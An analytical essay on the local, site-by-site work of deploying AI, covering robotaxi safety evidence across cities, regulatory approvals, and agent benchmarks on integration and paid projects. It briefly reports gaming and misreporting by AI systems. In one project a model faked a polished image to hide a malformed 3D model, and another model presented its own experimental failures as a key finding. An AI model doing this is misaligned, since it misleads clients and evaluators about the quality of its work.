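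Three things can justify giving miles from the old cities a high weight overall. The software should be the same in both places. This is roughly true of Waymo's cities, but the company releases new versions regularly, so the oldest miles were driven by software it no longer uses. The roads and weather should be similar too. Finally, the company can watch common events in the new city as early signs. If minor injuries and hard braking happen as often there as in the old cities, that is some evidence that rarer accidents with the same causes will too, but it isn't evidence about accidents with other causes, such as floods.

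### Starting small

No company waits for 75 million miles of driving before it opens a city, and this is reasonable because a small fleet can gather evidence at little risk. Even if a new robotaxi were ten times as deadly as a human driver, the chance of a death in its first 100,000 miles would be only about 1 per cent. A clean record from the small fleet can then support a larger one.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety* (2022) when this reasoning is sound. They require only a limit on the chance of an accident in the next stretch of operation, which is weaker than proof that the car matches a human driver. Their method combines past miles with engineers' prior confidence, from design reviews and simulation, that the system was safe.

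In a simplified version, engineers believe with probability θ that the system practically never has a serious accident, and they assume the worst about the remaining possibility. After M clean miles, the chance of an accident in the next m miles is at most the largest value, over all rates λ, of

(1 − θ) e^(−λM) (1 − e^(−λm)) / (θ + (1 − θ) e^(−λM))

The worst case is a moderately dangerous car, because a very dangerous one would almost certainly have crashed already and a slightly dangerous one will probably get through the next stretch of driving too.

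| Earlier confidence that the system is safe (θ) | Chance of an accident in the next M/10 miles | Chance of an accident in the next M miles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | at most 2.6% | at most 17% |
| 90% | at most 0.4% | at most 2.6% |

A company can thus expand in steps that are small compared with the miles it has already driven, and learn from each one. If θ is zero, however, the formula gives no useful limit, so a clean record can only add to other reasons for trusting a system.

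The reasoning also holds only if future driving resembles past driving. Doubling the number of cars on the same streets meets that condition, but moving from quiet suburbs to a city centre may not. When it doesn't, M in the formula should be the weighted miles described above.

### Waymo's record by city

The crash data Waymo publishes for each of its five longest-running areas is the best evidence on how well safety carries over from one site to another. The table shows crashes per million miles up to June 2026, regardless of fault. The human figures cover drivers in the same counties, adjusted for where in the county Waymo drives most.

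| Area | Driverless miles | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, people | Serious or fatal, Waymo | Serious or fatal, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
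| All five | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Overall, Waymo had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The 95 per cent reduction works out to about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

Waymo's injury rate also varied much less from place to place than the human rate did. Its highest rate, in Los Angeles, was 1.7 times its lowest, while the human rate in San Francisco was 3.4 times that in Phoenix. If the cars had learned habits that suited only Phoenix, their rate should have jumped in Atlanta, but it rose only modestly. This is the strongest argument for a high w among American cities.

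It applies only to cities like these five. None of them has much snow, and the total leaves out every city where Waymo launched in 2026, including Miami, Dallas and Houston. Waymo also chose which cities to enter first.

Local evidence on injuries can build up quickly. By the end of March, Waymo had driven 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta, and Waymo (2026) reported that its 86 per cent reduction in injury crashes there was already statistically significant. That was too few miles to show a significant reduction in serious injuries. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance. Waymo had none, but a car only as safe as a human driver would also have had none 30 per cent of the time. After three more months of driving, that chance fell to about 15 per cent. If Waymo still has no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, it should fall below 5 per cent at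 around 13.6 million miles, which Waymo was on course to reach there by the end of 2026.

Whether Waymo's robotaxis look safer than human drivers in Austin can depend on the measure. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. For every million miles, it found 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reported that the robotaxis crashed more often than people did in Austin. Waymo began driving there without anyone at the wheel only in March 2024, so the study had few Austin miles. Waymo's own data to June 2026, which count only more serious outcomes, show 84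 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin than for human drivers.

### Matching the human benchmark to the place and the hour

All these comparisons need a human crash rate for the same conditions. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (July 2026) argues that national averages overstate the risk in some places and understate it in others. On ordinary streets, drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. A national average makes Boston look about three times as dangerous as it is and Memphis about a third as dangerous. Ordinary streets also had 2.3 times the fatal crash rate of freeways.

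Crash risk also depends on the hour. Only 1.5 per cent of human driving happens between midnight and 4 a.m., but crash rates then are 2 to 6 times the average, depending on the city and the day. Waymo's cars drive four times that share of their miles overnight. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes with human driving at the same times and in the same counties. Over 127 million miles, the fleet had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 189 of the avoided crashes fell between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

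This argument benefits Waymo, since a benchmark that includes more night driving is easier to beat, but it is correct and applies equally to Tesla or any other operator. It also means that the safer a city's human drivers are, the more evidence a robotaxi needs to show that it matches them. If an average city requires 275 million miles, Memphis would require about 95 million and Boston about 800 million. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, less than half the American rate, so showing that a robotaxi matches it would take about 600 million miles.

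Waymo itself says that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison with human drivers.

### Floods and roadworks

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected the water, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it away, but nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026). Quartz mentions several Waymo cars that entered submerged roads.

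By then the company had driven more than 200 million miles, about nine-tenths of them in Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles, which get less rain than Texas or Florida. w was close to zero for deep water on a fast road, and no one could have seen that from the total mileage.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded to the flooding problem in San Antonio the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where its cars could drive if there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall covering all 3,791 cars capable of driving without a person. A car in Nashville therefore had the restriction before it first encountered a flood.

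This temporary measure limited service without fixing the underlying problem. In May, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) noted that Waymo still had to describe its final remedy to the agency, and The Next Web (2026) reported that engineers were working on a permanent software fix. The temporary measure also requires a person or program to identify the fast roads that flood in each city.

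A Waymo recall over roadworks shows that a fix prompted by mistakes in one area may not prevent slightly different mistakes in another. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones on the freeway. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

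Waymo again restricted freeway driving, then wrote new software that recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one. All of its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June, six weeks after the Bay Area incidents, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

The flooding recall covered Waymo's whole driverless fleet. The roadworks recall covered only the cars with its fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a person. In each case the cars had the same fault, whatever city they drove in. Evidence carries over between cities because the cars share software, but this also means a mistake can appear in many cars at once. This weakens the 3/M rule, which assumes that events happen independently. Seven cars entered the same kind of construction zone on one day, so a fleet could go tens of millions of miles without such an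 event and then have several within hours. If those miles included only a few closures of that type, the mileage makes the evidence look broader than it is.

### Extending a safety case to a new city

Since miles alone can't show before a launch that a system is safe enough, companies also write a safety case. This is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover. Under the standard, developers state their claims, explain why the evidence supports them and have an independent assessor check the result. It sets no required mileage or pass mark.

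A safety case applies to an operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. Entering a new city usually changes that domain. The developer does not have to write a new case, but must find out which parts of the old one still hold. For Denver, which has snowy winters, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers list the differences between Denver and the existing cities, such as ice, snow that hides lane markings, and snowploughs.
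2. They go through the existing claims and mark those that depend on a condition Denver lacks. The claim that the car stops in time may rest on tests with dry or wet roads, whereas the claim that it recognises a red light may need only a check with snow on the signal.
3. They gather new evidence for the marked claims. Waymo did winter training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York, Quartz reports, so some of Denver's evidence came from other places with snow.
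4. Where the evidence is still thin, they narrow the domain, for example by keeping the cars parked during heavy snow.
5. They choose measurements that would reveal a mistaken claim, such as how often the wheels slip more than predicted, and decide what level should stop the service.

The amount of work depends on how many ways a new city differs from those already covered, not on how many streets it has. A second snowy city should need much less work than the first. Factory engineers do much the same when they assess a new robot cell under ISO 10218 and reuse what still applies from the assessment of an identical one.

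The method fails if nobody lists the difference that matters. In San Antonio the car could detect the water, so a test with a flooded lane on a fast road would probably have exposed the problem. But a list of differences between Texas and Arizona might well have included floods without anyone asking whether slowing down was enough.

Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, then checks that decision against the crash record. It argues that each good result builds confidence that the same process will work in the next area. This claim is about the company's method rather than the car, and the five-city record gives it some support. The two recalls are evidence against it, but neither involved a reported injury.

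### What regulators ask for

Governments differ mainly in how much they want to see before a launch and in how large an area one approval covers.

| Place | Who decides | What an approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| California | The vehicle department and the utilities commission | An area on a map, extended on request |
| Texas | The state vehicle department | The whole state |
| Florida | No driverless permit | The whole state is open |
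| Britain | National government, with consent from local licensing authorities for taxi-like services | The area named in the permit |
| Germany | A federal authority for the car and a state authority for the area | Each operating area |

California comes closest to treating each area as a new site. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides where driverless cars may operate, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. In November 2025 the department published a larger operating area for Waymo. The company submitted a passenger safety plan for that area in January 2026 and added material on unaccompanied minors and service disruptions in May, according to a Mercury News article republished by Mass Transit. The commission approved the plan in August, nine months after the department published the larger area. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up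 robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) lists San Diego and Sacramento as the new markets.

One application covered an area stretching from the wine country north of San Francisco to the Mexican border. But approval didn't mean that service would start everywhere. Scott Moura, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, told the Mercury News that the timing would depend on performance rather than a schedule, and that cars without a data connection could get stuck.

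California also requires a safety case and expects testing on its own roads. Draft rules that the vehicle department published in 2025 would require 50,000 miles at each stage of testing. By the 3/M rule, 50,000 miles without an event show only that such events happen less than once every 17,000 miles. That mileage can reveal a badly flawed system, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a person. Waymo recorded more than 13 million test miles in the state before it got its commercial permit, while Tesla had logged 562 miles since 2016, according to EVXL.

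Texas had no state permit for driverless cars until a 2025 law required companies to get authorisation. A company must certify, among other things, that its cars can obey traffic laws, record their driving and come to a safe stop if the system fails. Florida requires similar abilities and at least $1 million of insurance for a robotaxi network, but no permit or test miles. In both states, cities can't add their own driving rules.

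Tesla's choice of cities fits these differences. In July, the company offered driverless rides in six areas, all in Texas and Florida, while its San Francisco service still had a safety driver (Juurikas 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles*).

The difference in state rules seems to have mattered less for Waymo. The company needed California's approval to open in San Diego and no such approval in Tampa, yet both cities went from staff-only rides to open service in the same three months. Waymo ran staff-only rides in San Diego while the commission was still considering its plan, so most of the wait overlapped with other work. Florida's lighter rules gave Tampa no visible head start, though Waymo may have chosen to launch in the two cities together.

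Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver. The government planned to allow passenger pilots from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. A taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London, so a company may have to get consent separately in each city.

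The European Union approves the driving system of a vehicle type under a 2022 regulation, which initially limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year. National authorities still decide where the cars may operate. Germany's 2021 law requires approval for each operating area as well as for the car.

The EU regulation also suggests a safety target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 miles an hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, and the 3/M rule would require 750 million miles without a death to show it. No one could be expected to drive that far before approval under a regulation that initially allowed 1,500 cars a year, so approval rests on audits, simulation and track tests instead.

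Tesla is seeking a different kind of approval in Europe for its supervised system, under an exemption for new technology known as Article 39. The evidence in Tesla's *Article 39* includes 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision caused by the system, and more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities. The miles show a rate below one such collision per 264,000 miles with a person ready to take over. They don't show how often the car would crash without that person, or how it would drive in countries where Tesla did not test it.

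## Whether AI can do the local work itself

Much of the local work happens at a computer. Engineers write the code that connects an agent to an accounts system, prepare its test cases and draft the documents behind a safety case. These are among the tasks AI does best, so AI systems may come to do much of the work of adapting themselves to each site. The hours of labour per site could then fall much faster than they did for American solar crews, who cut their labour per home by 10 per cent a year.

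### Agents that write the connecting code

To connect two business systems, an engineer learns how each one stores its records, writes a program that converts between them, runs it on sample data and fixes what breaks. A coding agent follows the same steps, but it can read all the code of both systems and repeat a test hundreds of times overnight.

The largest jobs of this kind with published times are migrations, in which engineers move existing software to a new language, library or version. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described a migration of 50 million lines of code that took one day instead of the two months a team would have needed. Its successor, Fable 5.2, has helped Anthropic's engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Joe Haddad, an engineer at the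 web company Vercel, told Anthropic that his team used Fable 5.2 to finish in a few days projects on which it had spent weeks with other models. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) points out that Anthropic selected such testimonials for the launch, so they are probably among the best results.

Migrations suit agents unusually well because an agent can run the old and new programs on the same input and compare the outputs. When a company connects an agent to its warehouse system for the first time, it has no old version to compare with, so people have to decide what a correct result looks like.

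When agents have no such comparison, they succeed about half the time on a demanding test. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether an open-source project's maintainers would accept a model's changes to its code. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent at its best setting and 45.3 per cent at a cheaper one, which cost an average of $6.72 per task. That would buy about four minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Letting the agent try first therefore makes sense, even if it fails more often than not, as long as someone can spot the failures quickly.

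### One standard for many connections

AI developers used to write a separate connection between each model and each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 and that OpenAI and Google adopted in 2025, gives them a common format. It works in four steps:

1. The owner of a tool, such as an accounts package, writes a small program called a server. The server holds a list of what the tool can do, such as finding an invoice or recording a payment, and the details each action needs.
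2. An AI application connects to the server and requests the list.
3. The model reads the list, chooses an action and fills in the details.
4. The server carries out the action and returns the result to the model.

Connecting M models to N tools takes M × N separate connections, but only M + N pieces of software if everyone follows the standard. For 20 models and 500 tools, that is 520 pieces of software instead of 10,000 connections, or about 95 per cent fewer. Adding a model under the standard takes one piece of software instead of 500 new connections.

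A single company gains less from the standard. Suppose the building-supplies wholesaler from the section on business software uses one model and 12 systems. It needs 12 connections without the standard and 13 pieces of software with it, so the standard saves it work only if others have already written most of those pieces. Vendors of common packages have good reason to write a server once for all their customers, which turns a setup cost into a development cost. No vendor will do that for a program a company wrote itself, and Cisco had 250 custom applications in 2014. But agents can write many of these servers too, since they are short programs in a well-documented format.

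A standard connection delivers records but not their meaning. If the server returns an invoice marked "status 7", somebody still has to tell the model that 7 means the buyer disputes the amount. The company also has to decide what the agent may do once it is connected.

### Using the screens that are already there

An agent can use a program without a special connection by operating it as a clerk would. Software takes a screenshot, the model chooses where to click or what to type, and the software takes another screenshot to show the result. This is most useful for old systems that other software can't connect to directly.

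OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. The time per task almost halved, but failures fell by only a fifth. Scores are lower on AutomationBench, which tests whole business workflows. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9 per cent on it and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 per cent.

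How much a failure rate matters depends on whether the failures are visible. Suppose the wholesaler's agent failed on 27 per cent of its 6,000 invoices a month. If it flagged each failure, the clerks would spend about 135 hours a month on those invoices instead of 500 hours on all of them. If it entered wrong figures without warning, they would have to check every invoice and might save no time.

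Working through screens may also reduce upkeep. Older automation software replays recorded clicks and fails when a button moves, whereas a model can look for the button. Since upkeep limits how many sites a workforce can maintain, reducing it could matter more in the long run than faster setup. However, running costs are higher because the model has to interpret a new picture of the screen after every click. A company would probably use screens for rare tasks and pay for a direct connection for frequent ones, such as processing thousands of invoices.

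### Learning a site from its records

A new employee learns a job by reading the handbook, copying a colleague's work and accepting corrections. A general model can do the reading in minutes if somebody gives it the right documents.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, suggests that finding those documents is often the hard part. The September 2025 report analysed how companies used the model inside their own software and found that those giving it complex tasks tended to supply long inputs. Anthropic infers that a lack of context could hold back other companies whose information is scattered or not yet digital, and that they may have to reorganise and build new data systems first. The evidence is indirect, since complex tasks may simply involve long documents, however well a company keeps its files.

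The kinds of work companies automated first fit the same explanation. About 44 per cent of business use was for computing and mathematical tasks, and in its next report Anthropic still found Claude's use concentrated on certain tasks, mostly related to coding. Software projects already keep much of their local knowledge in files, including the code, its tests and a history of changes. But models are also better at coding than at most other work, which could explain the pattern instead.

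Anthropic adds that any single barrier could prevent adoption. A task may need better reasoning than the model has, data the company can't reach, or an approval that doesn't exist. As an invented example, if 80 per cent of companies could meet each of these three needs, independently of the others, about 51 per cent could adopt. A model with perfect reasoning would raise that to 64 per cent, and the rest would still lack data, approval or both.

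### The Remote Labor Index

Tests on paid work give a broader view of what agents can do alone. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that human professionals, mostly freelancers, had already completed. The projects include 3D models, videos, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

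In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. According to a table reproduced in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026), Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent in mid-2026 and Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November. Fable 5.1, released two months before Fable 5.2, had scored 17.9 per cent. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) singles out Fable 5.2's score as proof that the model can handle tasks that were previously impossible.

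Better models are only part of the reason for the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how the testers also improved the agents' setup. By mid-2026, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a separate AI critic that sent back poor work for revision. Companies can make the same improvements, so an agent that fails at a site today may succeed there using the same model with a better setup.

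However, the index tests almost no local knowledge. The professional who did each job supplied the brief and the files, and the researchers checked that these contained everything an agent would need. They excluded projects that required physical labour, dealings with other people, or a wait before anyone could judge the result. They also excluded back-end development because evaluators could not easily assess it in a web browser. Those exclusions cover much of what a forward-deployed engineer does.

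The 41.3 per cent therefore applies to work that can start once somebody has written down what the client wants and gathered the files. Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks come without a company's policies, processes or strategy. They expect high scores to change jobs rather than eliminate them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. At a new site, writing the brief could become the largest part of the work.

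### Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, ran a test with much more local context by giving models its own employees' work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

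In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, but no model met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

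Two of the October mistakes had different causes. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still designed an overcrowded chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. The model had the local knowledge but did not apply it. GPT-6 Astra planned an experiment that allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. That error would have been just as bad at any other organisation, so more local documents would probably not have prevented it.

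The scores therefore reflect both unfamiliarity with Epoch and poor general judgement. Giving the models a few rounds of correction, as a manager would give a new employee, would help to separate the two. Because the models get only one attempt, the scores probably understate how useful they would be in an ordinary office. But Epoch is an easy site by most standards, since its staff work on computers and an agent can see most of what it needs through a single login.

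Epoch also dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the organisation now partly automates that step in its daily work. A model that meets 82 per cent of the requirements saves some effort, but a person still has to find and fix the rest. Automation saves more effort once a task no longer needs that check, which can happen for one task long before the others.

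### What is left over

Even much better agents would leave five kinds of local work for people.

- **Permission.** An agent can draft a request for access to the payroll records, but someone with authority has to grant it. In hospitals and banks, the law also limits what that person may agree to.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** The rule about the timber merchant's extra 3 per cent was in the senior clerk's head, so an agent could not have learned it from the wholesaler's handbook.
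- **Physical installation.** Someone has to bolt down the robot, wire the depot's chargers and put the cameras in place. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, observes that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many.
- **Tests that need real time.** A trial that has to cover the year-end accounts can't finish before the year does, and a hospital's silent trial has to wait for patients to arrive, however fast the software works.
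- **A person who answers for the result.** If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the bank and the auditors will want to speak to a manager. Vonk writes that responsibility stays with whoever gave the instruction, even if a thousand agents did the work.

AI also creates some work, since somebody has to check what the agents produce. In one demonstration, over 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 spent eight days building an operating system, and Vonk warns that such a large output needs checking on the same scale.

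Other AI systems could do some of the checking, but they have been poor at it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until it matched human evaluators on older models, but it passed far too many projects by newer ones. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3 and 8.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the actual 3D model was malformed. A judge that can't reliably open and inspect the 3D file will miss that. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it could help to compare two versions of an agent.

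### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest to limit the total. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 70 per cent of site work ten times faster. That part then takes 7 per cent of the original time and the remaining 30 per cent takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 37 per cent of the original time and is 2.7 times faster. If AI did the 70 per cent instantly, the job would be only 3.3 times faster.

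The table applies this to the wholesaler's invoice agent, using invented hours. In the middle column, AI does the first four kinds of work ten times faster. In the last column, the remaining work also takes fewer hours.

| Work | Hours now | First four kinds ten times faster | Remaining work shrinks too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the data | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| Building and running tests | 60 | 6 | 6 |
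| Writing rules and documents | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Setting up monitoring | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Arranging permissions | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Finding unwritten rules | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Reviewing the trial | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Sign-off | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 400 | 148 | 93 |
| Times faster | | 2.7 | 4.3 |

In the middle column, the four kinds of work that AI can't yet speed up take 120 of the 148 hours. A model that did the other work a hundred times faster would save only another 25 hours, less than the 55 saved in the last column. If people need a tenth of the original time to check the agent's share, that adds 28 hours and the job becomes only 2.3 times faster.

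The result depends on the 70 per cent figure, which is an assumption and will differ from one kind of site to another. In the typical robot cell described earlier, controls, integration and programming made up about 29 per cent of the cost, so making that part ten times cheaper would make the cell only 1.4 times cheaper. If 90 per cent of the work at a software company suited AI, the same tenfold gain would make the whole job 5.3 times faster.

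Amdahl's law also gives every hour the same weight, no matter who works it, but engineers are the scarce workers. Suppose one engineer does all 400 hours now. If the wholesaler's own staff took over the permissions, the trial review and the sign-off, the engineer would work only 78 of the remaining 148 hours and could fit out five times as many companies as before. The staff's hours would still cost money, but every company already has clerks.

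The project's length falls proportionally much less than the engineer's hours do. At 40 hours a week, the engineer's 400 hours take 10 weeks. Add an eight-week trial and a four-week wait for approval, and the project lasts 22 weeks. Cutting the hours to 148 shortens the project to 15.7 weeks, which is 1.4 times faster, and cutting them to 93 shortens it to 14.3 weeks.

### Which of these are likely to shrink

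Unwritten knowledge looks the most likely to shrink, because records often show what people decided even when the reasons aren't written down. An agent could compare three years of invoices with what the clerks paid and notice that they always accepted the timber merchant's extra 3 per cent. It could then ask the senior clerk about that supplier, which would take a minute of her time instead of a week with an engineer sitting beside her. This works only where the records show the decision. If the clerk settles disputes by telephone and enters only the final amount, the agent will see the result but not the arguments behind it.

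Permission could become easier to get as companies set up a single login and one set of rules for all their agents. If agents build a good record, managers should also be more willing to grant them access. But a more capable agent can do more damage with the same access, so some companies may become stricter.

Physical work will probably change slowly, although models are improving at it. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent on a test with a simulated robot, up from 27.6 per cent for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic has shown the newer model controlling physical robots on tasks it had never trained for. But someone still has to deliver and install the first robot before it can help install anything else.

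The tests that need real time are harder to judge. A common reply to the worry about safety evidence is that AI will also speed up the writing of tests and safety documents, and this is right for much of the work. When Waymo enters a city with different weather, an agent could go through the safety case, mark every claim that depends on the old conditions, and write thousands of simulated scenes to test those claims. It might find cases like the flooded lane on a fast road that Waymo was unprepared for in San Antonio.

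Better tests can also reduce the miles a company needs before it expands. Under Bishop and colleagues' method, the same clean record supports a larger expansion if engineers had more reason to trust the system beforehand, and AI-written tests could give them that reason. But thousands of tests that share the same blind spot would give them very little.

Faster drafting doesn't speed up review, either, so if every company can produce a safety case in a week, assessors will have longer queues unless they use AI too. The Center for AI Safety's judge shows the risk that an AI assessor may give the newest systems the most lenient assessments, even though people know least about them.

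Most settings will probably still have a person who answers for the result, because laws and contracts assign liability to people and companies. But the hours that person spends on checking can fall. A finance manager who had to approve all 6,000 invoices a month would need a large staff, while one who checked a random 1 per cent would have 60 to review. The manager might check even fewer if the vendor accepted the cost of wrong payments, as vendors who charge by results may be willing to do.

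## What site work implies for the pace of transformation

Site work slows economic transformation only to the extent that the transformation depends on changes at individual sites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most organisations to take decades to adapt to AI, while Aschenbrenner expects a capable enough AI worker to need hardly any site-specific engineering. Both make good arguments about the typical company, but some of the most valuable uses of AI may not require it to change at all.

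### Why adaptation could take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe even important technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but "on the timescale of decades". Researchers develop a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt last. Each stage has its own speed limit, so better models do little to accelerate the later ones.

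This is why Narayanan and Kapoor don't revise their forecast when a new model impresses or disappoints people. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that they expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) treats engineering at each site as only one of the barriers to AI deployment. The paper lists unreliable models, the work of connecting them to existing systems, unwritten professional knowledge, and regulation. Hiring more forward-deployed engineers would help with at most two of these.

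He uses software development as a test case because programmers took up AI agents early. He divides their job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering it, which includes connecting it to customers' systems. Coding was perhaps a third of the work, so by Amdahl's law a tool that coded instantly would make the whole job only 1.5 times faster. That figure probably understates what agents can do now, since he counts testing and maintenance as delivery and agents already do some of both.

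Narayanan's team also measured reliability separately from accuracy. An agent with a 70 per cent success rate might handle the same 70 per cent of tasks every time, or it might fail on any task three times in ten. A company can automate the tasks the first agent always gets right, but it can't safely hand over any task to the second. Among models that three leading developers released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

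In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI spreads slowly through safety-critical work but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems start to improve their own successors.

### The electric motor

Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite precedent is the electrification of factories. In an 1880s factory, a steam engine turned a long shaft near the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the whole shaft turned even if only one machine was working.

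Early buyers of electric motors replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. Narayanan describes this as a failed "drop-in replacement". The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey buildings.

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David used the slow electrification of American factories to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. According to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of his paper, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the factories' mechanical drive in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. They took roughly forty years from the start of the electrical age to reach about half. Productivity growth then sped up by five percentage points in the 1920s.

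The gains from steam were also slow to arrive. According to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) describes, they came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were a small part of the economy.

The electric motor is only a partial precedent for this argument. David attributed much of the delay in electrification to existing factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing, and a larger supply of electrical engineers would have done little to change that. Power was also a small part of a factory's costs, so a better source of it could save little by itself. An AI system that does a clerk's work saves money even if the company reorganises nothing, because wages are a large part of an office's costs.

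### The drop-in worker

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner uses the same phrase, "drop-in remote worker", for the opposite prediction. He describes an AI agent that joins a company much as a new employee does, reading its documents, using its existing software and exchanging messages with colleagues. Companies already know how to take on new staff, so they would have little else to set up.

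Sarma and colleagues summarise the argument that AI will spread rapidly, partly because competition between companies and between countries adds to the pressure to adopt it.

A company has to train each human recruit separately, but it can save what one AI worker learns about a timber merchant's invoices and give it to a thousand copies. The cost of learning a site would then be the same for one AI worker as for a thousand.

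Aschenbrenner expects the change to look sudden. Fitting a weak model into a company takes so much work that a drop-in AI worker could become available before most companies have finished. Those companies would then skip the fitting, and the economic value of AI would jump. If he is right, the hours of work per site will fall abruptly, and a forecaster who extends the trend from 2026 will miss the drop.

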